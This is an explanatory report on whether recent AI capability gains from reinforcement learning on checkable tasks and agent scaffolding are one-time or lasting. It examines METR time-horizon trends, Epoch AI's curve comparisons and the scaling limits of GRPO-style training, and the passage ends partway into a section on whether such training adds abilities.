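# Are AI gains from specialised training and agent scaffolding lasting or one-off?

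## What a one-time gain is, and how it differs from a lasting one

A one-time gain in artificial intelligence (AI) makes AI systems more capable but does not change how fast they improve afterwards. With a lasting gain, systems keep improving at a faster rate in later years. The two look alike while the improvement is under way, because both produce a steep rise in capability.

AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than before, especially at software work. Part of the improvement came from new kinds of training and better software around the models. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's advances on hard science and mathematics questions had come largely without larger training runs. They took this as a sign that developers have more such techniques to find. By contrast, *METR Time Horizons*,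 a blog post from early 2026, forecast a return to the older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once the new training made up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computation.

### How developers build a model and an agent

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its developer starts with pre-training, in which a neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function) repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. Each error leads to a small correction of the network's internal numbers. Pre-training has historically taken most of the computation. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is still poor at seeing a job through to the end.

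In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, something grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards the ones that succeeded. Much of the recent progress came from tasks that a computer can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, by October 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so they need more inference compute, the computation a model uses each time someone runs it.

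A coding-specialised model is a general model that its developer has trained further on programming work. OpenAI's Codex models are examples.

A model by itself takes in text and produces text. To get work done, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that connects the model to tools. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step, until the job is finished or the budget runs out. The model and scaffold together make an agent, so a developer can improve an agent without changing the model.

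### The time horizon

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in 2025.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks that a computer can score. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a human three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. Researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one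 person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where good human times were missing, researchers estimated them, most often for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Agents then attempt every task several times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

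p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure estimates β and h. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. The agent's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

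Plotting each model's horizon against its release date shows the trend. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling has the same height. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, and faster doubling as a steeper one. The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated a doubling time of about three months for models released since 2024.

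A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

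A horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even within software, the human times come from people new to the project. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so a task that takes a contractor two hours may take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

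This helps to explain why figures from inside AI companies look so much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's real work at about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than an estimate based on benchmark scores. Naam allows that the difference between experts and generally skilled programmers could explain up to a factor of ten. The rest is probably because real work is messier. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely penalise mistakes, and concludes from these and other faults that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about AI replacing human workers.

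That conclusion goes too far if the question is how fast models improve at a defined kind of task. An unusually hard or easy sample of tasks moves every model's horizon in the same direction, so the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times under various assumptions and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3.

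The time horizon has another weakness, which bears more directly on whether gains last. Its tasks can be scored by a computer, and any such task can also be used for reinforcement learning, as the note for METR points out. The time horizon therefore covers the kind of work that recent training improves most, so a rise in it could overstate progress on other work.

### Algorithmic progress and compute-equivalent gain

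Time horizons measure how much agents have improved, but they don't separate the causes. Developers have spent more on computation every year and have also found better ways to use it. These better ways are called algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that give the same performance for less computation. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the training computation, algorithmic progress over the year was threefold.

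Compute-equivalent gain extends the idea to any improvement, including one unrelated to training. It is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with one unit of computation scores 50 on a test, and a new scaffold raises its score to 60. If reaching 60 with the old scaffold would have required a model trained with four units, the new scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of four.

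Measuring gains by the extra training needed to match them puts a better scaffold, a cleaner data set and a round of reinforcement learning on one scale. A threefold gain and a fourfold gain combine to make a twelvefold gain only if they fix different weaknesses, and the size of each gain depends on the test and the size of the model. The measure is meaningless when no amount of extra training would produce the same improvement. For example, a model that cannot open a file cannot repair the program inside it, however long its pre-training.

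### Three shapes of gain

On a logarithmic plot of time horizon against date, steady progress appears as a straight line. A one-time gain moves the line up without changing its slope. The move can be sudden, as when a better scaffold comes out, or take a couple of years, as when developers raise spending on a new kind of training from almost nothing to a large share of the budget.

A gain is repeatable if developers can make it again at a bearable cost. Repeatable gains sustain growth even if each improvement behind them is one-time. If a laboratory finds a new training method every year, and each method lifts the horizon once by the same factor, the horizon keeps growing at a constant rate. The optimistic reading in Bengio and colleagues differs from the forecast of a slowdown on this point, since one can accept that a particular method will run out and still expect a successor.

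A self-reinforcing gain speeds up the search for the next gain, so progress accelerates. The usual candidate is AI that does AI research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes a loop in which a company hands coding and experiments to its model, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and the one after that arrives sooner still.

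A small calculation shows how much the shape matters. Let a model start with a horizon of one hour. Two years of 7-month doublings make about 3.4 doublings, which gives about 11 hours. Two years of 3.5-month doublings make twice as many, and the result is about 116 hours. Carrying on for two more years gives these horizons, in hours:

| Path | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
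| 7-month doublings throughout | 1 | 11 | 116 |
| 3.5-month doublings for two years, then 7-month doublings | 1 | 116 | 1,250 |
| 3.5-month doublings throughout | 1 | 116 | 13,400 |
| First doubling takes 7 months, each later one a tenth less than the one before | 1 | 16 | 2,050 |

If growth falls back to the old pace after two years, the model is by then about eleven times ahead of the steady 7-month path. It is still eleven times ahead at the end of year four, although the gap in hours has widened from 105 to more than 1,100. The lead in time also stays at two years, because the steady path reaches 116 hours in year four and the faster path reached it in year two. *METR Time Horizons* does the same calculation for the actual fast period of 2024 and 2025 and also finds a lead of about tenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

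If the 3.5-month pace continues instead, the lead over the steady path grows by a year every year. A lasting gain in level therefore differs from a lasting gain in speed, but in this example the two look the same at the two-year mark, when both fast paths stand at 116 hours. The self-reinforcing path looks unimpressive at that point, but two years later it has overtaken the path that sped up only once.

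However, a bend in the line may come from the measure rather than from self-reinforcement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps and look the same on the plot. They see no reason in principle why the present relationship between task length and difficulty should hold for longer tasks. METR already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An AI that matched humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the line might eventually turn upwards even if the underlying skill improved at a constant rate.

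### Four tests

The height of the line cannot show whether a method's gain is one-time or lasting, but four questions about other evidence can help.

One test of a lasting gain is whether it persists when the budget and scaffold are held fixed. A new model often arrives with new software around it and permission to write far more text per task, and any of the three could explain a better score. Running the old and new models in the same scaffold under the same spending limit separates the model's effect from the other two. Even a routine software change can matter. When METR repeated its original tasks in different testing software, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, though both shifts were within the margins of error. A gain that disappears under fixed conditions may still be worth having, but it has to be paid for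 again with every use.

The gain from a method can grow, hold steady or shrink as models get larger. Developers usually test a method on small models before they risk a large training run. If the compute-equivalent gain is three for a small model and still three for a large one, the advantage lasts as models grow. If it falls towards one, larger models would have reached about the same level without the method. If it increases with scale, the method becomes more valuable as training budgets rise.

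Whether a gain lasts depends partly on whether it transfers, meaning that performance also improves on tasks the training did not target. Average scores can hide whether this has happened, because results can vary widely between tasks. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A gain limited to the training tasks can grow little once the model has mastered them, and developers must then build new tasks for the next field.

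A single steep stretch of improvement could reflect either a one-time jump or faster growth. Three or four successive generations of models, each better than the last by a similar factor, would be much harder to explain as a one-time gain. The cost of each step also matters, because a method that needs ten times more computation for each further improvement of the same size soon becomes too expensive to continue, even if it still works.

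## What the trends show: a single jump or faster growth

The record since 2024 rules out a single sudden step, because several successive generations of models have each lengthened the time horizon by a large factor. It is much harder to tell whether the faster pace will last, because it has lasted only about two or three years so far, and developers could take that long to phase in a one-time gain.

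### METR's estimates

The March 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon gave a main estimate of one doubling every seven months, but noted that the pace might have quickened in 2024 to one every three to five months. The faster figure was based on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

The case for a faster pace grew stronger in January 2026, when METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Much of this shift came from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

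In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. An extra term in the calculation had made every model's success curve too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded at 14.5 hours in February, came down to 12. These are the main readings on the enlarged task set:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
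|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |

Only the last row includes the March correction. If we take the figures at face value, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.7, and about every three months between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6. Some releases did not lengthen it. Akimov gives 390 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding-specialised model, and 394 for the older GPT-5.2.

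The pace surprised people who follow the measure closely. Cotra predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5, partly because the newest models had stayed on the fast trend.

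METR's plot on this task set ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours. The version Anthropic launched would probably have scored higher. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, notes that METR tested an early version that seems to have been notably less capable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results on 20 November. Some of the new tasks should take humans far longer than any in the old set. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is evidence against a sharp slowdown in 2026, though under the forecast in *METR Time Horizons* the old pace could return as late as 2027.

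### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

METR tests mostly software work, so the speed-up could be specific to its tasks. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked for the same speed-up in four measures. One was METR's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale. Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch built the other two for the study, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems.

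The mathematics index relies on a method from educational testing. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating all of these together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The WeirdML index uses a version of the same formula, adjusted for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

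Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a single straight line, meaning steady progress. The second used separate lines for reasoning models and all others, which allowed for a jump, a change of slope or both. The third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

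A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date and measured the error on those released in the next six months. Then it added one more data point and repeated the test. The earliest cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizon and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it dropped individual models or blocks of data. It tried four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large developers, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

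The pair of separate lines did best overall for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models had. Several steepening curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch doesn't commit to an exact growth rate.

This is good evidence that progress sped up rather than just jumping once, but much weaker evidence that the faster pace will last. Each of the eight curves has a steady pace, a single change of pace or continuing acceleration. None has a fast period followed by a return to the old pace, so the comparison couldn't have favoured that outcome even if it were true. Epoch also chose the candidate curves in 2026, when the break was already visible, and testing on later models doesn't fully remove the advantage of hindsight.

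WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch offers two explanations. The first is that the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on work under such tight limits. The second is that there may be too little data to detect a break, since the record covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

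If WeirdML V2 shows no speed-up because developers didn't train for its conditions, the gain from the new training is narrow and could fade once models master the targeted skills. If the record is too short, its results are almost no evidence about acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted the benchmark's results into task lengths and found that a single curve, doubling about every five months, fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026. That is faster than METR's long-run pace and slower than its recent one. However, a language model estimated how long the tasks would take humans, and the analysis covers nearly the same short period, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

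### Why a jump can pass for faster growth

Suppose the horizon has been doubling every seven months and now stands at one hour. On one path, a new training method multiplies it by four during the next few months, on top of the old pace, which then continues. On the other, the doubling time drops at once to 3.5 months. The horizons, in hours, would be:

| Months from now | Fourfold jump, then the old pace | Faster growth |
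|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 18 | 24 | 35 |
| 24 | 43 | 116 |

METR's margin of error has typically been a factor of two in each direction, while the two paths differ by only about a fifth after a year and by half after 18 months. They separate clearly in the second year, but by then both are above 16 hours, where METR no longer trusts its measurements. A reading at six months would help if a record-setting model came out then, but METR's January estimate of the trend since 2023 uses only 11 such models. The comparison is a little easier than the margins suggest because all models attempt the same tasks, so some errors cancel out (METR, 2026).

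The real data are similarly ambiguous. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results: constant doubling, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The average forecast for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with constant doubling and November 2027 with one of the accelerating curves. The curve that levels off almost never reached that horizon.

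A METR researcher replied that the post had used only models since 2023, and that constant doubling or slight acceleration would probably fit best across all models since 2019. METR also objects to fitting curves that level off, because the data show no slowdown yet and small differences in the measurements therefore lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Both replies are fair, and the early models do make extreme curves less plausible. But how GPT-2 compares with GPT-3 has no bearing on whether a speed-up that began in 2024 will end in 2027. When the post's author added the older models, the results changed little, apart from a visible kink in the data that no smooth curve fit well.

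Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the trend in Anthropic's models can't be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace once the company's unreleased models are included. One could argue for that explanation from the public models alone.

### Too few long tasks

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To place an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model reliably fails, and its longest tasks take humans about 30 hours. METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the original estimate of 14.5 hours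 to something like 8 or 20.

A check by METR shows how much horizon estimates can depend on a few tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the difference came from a few AI research tasks that involve optimising something, which the model is especially good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. With the lower figure, the doubling time between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 is about six months instead of three and a half.

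Small samples also affected earlier readings. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all of the about six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post adds that the topics are public, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

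The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Many of the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for it might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

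Random errors of this kind mostly make individual horizons less precise, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time much more stable than those horizons. An error that grows with task length would be a bigger problem, because recent models get most of their lead from long tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out, and METR's note acknowledges, that consistently high or low guesses for long tasks could distort estimates of the 2025 acceleration.

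METR could reduce the uncertainty by adding more long tasks and timing more people. But it pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could leave their jobs for a month to do it.

### Does the curve-fitting create the trend?

Some critics suspect that the exponential trend comes from the formula used to calculate time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* used only each model's overall success rate, not which tasks it had solved, and still found steady exponential growth. A commenter on the post noted that o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The nine-point gain from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a roughly threefold increase in time horizon.

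A METR employee replied in the same discussion that the logistic curve doesn't cause the exponential trend, since other curves, even a crude straight line, give the same result. The employee attributed the trend to METR's tasks being spread evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' raw scores rising at a steady rate. Another commenter estimated success rates separately around each task length, without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider margins of error.

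Besides time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's plotted values, so the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes does not seem to have caused the bend in METR's plot. But the flat stretch does mean that the plot's vertical axis is better read as a scale of ability than as literal hours.

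The choice of formula affects a recent model's estimated time horizon more than it affects the trend. METR tried about ten alternatives on Opus 4.6, and reasonable ones lowered its 50% time horizon by up to 35%. At a 3.5-month doubling time, a 35% reduction is equivalent to about two months of progress.

### The 80% horizon

If models were improving evenly, their 80% and 50% horizons should grow at about the same pace, and for years they did. Early in 2026, commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two had diverged. One described the 80% plot as stagnant after GPT-4, steep while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and back on its earlier slope after o3. The 50% plot didn't slow down as clearly. The 80% pattern is what we would expect to see if a one-time gain had ended.

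METR's notes give several reasons for caution. One is that METR doesn't measure the two horizons independently. Both come from the same logistic curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, the horizon h and the steepness β. METR explains that if a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten, which can shorten the model's 80% horizon even though it is no worse at shorter tasks.

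Odd failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. The formula treats failure on a trivial task as almost impossible, so even a few such failures flatten the curve. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results had more successes than the real ones.

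METR also tried giving every model the same β, and this version predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative. With a common β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two trends must have the same slope. The divergence after o3 therefore depends on differences in β that METR has too little data to estimate well. Better fits tend to lower recent 50% horizons and raise 80% horizons, so the slowdown at 80% is probably largely an artefact, and the latest part of the 50% trend is probably somewhat too steep.

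Statisticians also disagree about how long the 80% horizons are. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR's figures are about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task, because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average. For Claude Opus 4.5, it put the horizon at about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. METR's researchers answered that their curve already reflects this variation, since they fit it to all the tasks at each length. Barry's own model, which treated tasks with measured human times separately from those with guessed times, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute matters for anyone deciding what to delegate to an agent, but it has little effect on the estimated pace of growth, because each definition changes all models' horizons by a similar factor.

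In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole January set contained.

### What can be inferred about causes

The timing of the speed-up suggests that reasoning models caused it, but several things changed during the same months. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more inference compute, rely more on reinforcement learning and train models to write out their reasoning. Reasoning models generally combine all three, so comparing them with other models can't show how much each change contributed. METR also chooses a scaffold to suit each model, so differences in scaffolding may have contributed too. Marcus credits much of the recent advance to code interpreters, automatic checking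 and harnesses. METR's graph can't be used to refute this, because it shows the combined performance of each model and its tools.

The dates don't match perfectly either. *METR Time Horizons* places the speed-up in early 2024 on both METR's tasks and Epoch's index, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until late that year. Either another improvement came first or the estimated date of the speed-up is off by several months, which is quite possible with so few models.

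The kind of task is better evidence. The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. METR's November tests included work that depends more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the idea that training on tasks with checkable answers drove the gains. But it only compares performance at one date, and models could be improving just as fast at judgement from a lower starting point.

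All these plots show progress over time, but not how much developers spent on each improvement. A line could stay straight because developers multiply their spending every year or because they keep finding better methods. To tell which, researchers have to vary one ingredient at a time, for example by giving the same pre-trained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning while keeping the scaffold and budget fixed.

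## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and how far it scales

Several groups have run experiments of this kind since 2025 and found that a model's success rate rises as developers do more reinforcement learning, but tends to level off at a ceiling that depends on the model, the tasks and the details of the method. Researchers still disagree about whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Some forecasters expected the gains to slow around 2026 because this training had started as a tiny share of developers' computation and would soon run out of room to grow. By November 2026, the results showed no clear slowdown.

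### How one training step works

A widely used version of the method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several attempts at the same task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The attempts differ because the software picks each piece of text partly at random. A checking program then compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

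Next, the training software calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The software then adjusts the model to make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. A cap keeps each adjustment small. The cycle repeats with the adjusted model and new tasks.

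Older methods trained a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task, which saves a lot of computation. But it needs many attempts at each task because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

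Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, the number that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, normally used. If 4 succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Other results give these values:

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
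|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A success changes the model a lot when it is rare and very little when it is routine. The model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves. If all 16 attempts at a task earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Very hard tasks are almost as useless, because when the chance of success is one in a thousand, more than 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success.

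The set of useful tasks therefore changes as the model improves. The model stops learning from easy tasks and can start learning from some that were previously too hard. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed a problem once the model solved it in at least 90% of attempts, and in their initial tests this raised the level at which the success rate flattened out. A developer who never adds harder tasks will eventually run out of useful ones, however much computation is available.

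The method also assigns credit crudely. Every piece of text in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when a program passes its tests, training also reinforces any unnecessary steps in that attempt. A correct mathematics answer earns full reward even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

To train a model on a task with reinforcement learning, developers need to be able to check the results automatically and run the task many times in parallel from the same starting point. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives this second requirement as one reason why models have improved faster at coding than at operating a computer. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising purchases on its real website. Developers can build imitation websites, though this takes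 a lot of human work.

### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) measuring how success grows with this training. Their main experiments used mathematics problems and a small model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They set aside 1,000 problems and regularly tested the model on them. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

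R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after reinforcement learning with computation C. R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Take a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1:

| Computation | Success rate |
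|---|---|
| One tenth of C_mid | 33% |
| C_mid | 45% |
| 10 times C_mid | 57% |
| 100 times C_mid | 60% |

The first two tenfold increases in the table each add about 12 percentage points, but the last adds between 2 and 3. A developer with only the first three results might have expected gains to continue at the earlier rate.

The curve predicts well under the conditions of the study. For the largest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. When they ran the same training three times, the estimated ceilings agreed to within about two percentage points. But each curve applies to one model and one set of training tasks, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The researchers left the study of agents to future work.

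Some improvements to the method raise the ceiling. One program writes the attempts and another does the training, and small rounding differences between the two distort the adjustments. Using more precise numbers in the last stage of the calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Two newer formulas for turning advantages into adjustments also beat a common older one by a wide margin. Larger batches of problems and longer answers slowed the model's early progress but improved its final performance.

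Model size also made a big difference. A larger model passed the small model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation, and its own ceiling was much higher. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added these results, ranks model size as the most effective of the four things the researchers scaled up. At Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, lower error in pre-training also led to better performance after reinforcement learning, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

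Other changes mostly help the model reach the same maximum success rate sooner. In many set-ups, the chips that generate attempts sit idle while others update the model. Keeping them all busy saved a lot of computation but barely changed the final success rate. Whether the model made 8 or 32 attempts per problem hardly mattered when the total number of attempts was held constant.

Whether a change raises the performance ceiling can depend on the rest of the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best settings and then undid them one at a time. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Higher numerical precision made little difference to the small model once the other settings were in place, though it still helped the larger one. Several of the improvements apparently fixed the same weakness, so a developer can't add up their separate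 gains.

For any one model, extra reinforcement learning on the same tasks gives a one-time gain that runs out as performance nears a ceiling. Developers can repeat the gain if they keep raising the ceiling with larger models, better pre-training, harder tasks or better methods. They can't reliably tell from short experiments with little compute which methods will raise it, because some methods that led in such experiments fell behind when given much more compute.

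Some developers report a simpler pattern, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score. Meta described such gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this straight-line rule with the S-shaped curve. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then extended the runs to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the computation. The straight line better predicted the rest of the mathematics-only run, but the run that mixed mathematics and coding began to level off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted.

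The two rules were often almost indistinguishable during the first 200 steps, so steady gains so far are weak evidence that a ceiling is far away. Both rules predicted mathematics scores much more reliably than coding and planning scores. A curve fitted to one kind of task may therefore predict another poorly.

### Does the training add abilities?

The ceiling matters more if it comes from the base model, the model before reinforcement learning. If the training only makes the base model's existing abilities more reliable, better methods can approach that limit but not raise it. Training that adds abilities could keep producing gains from the same base model.

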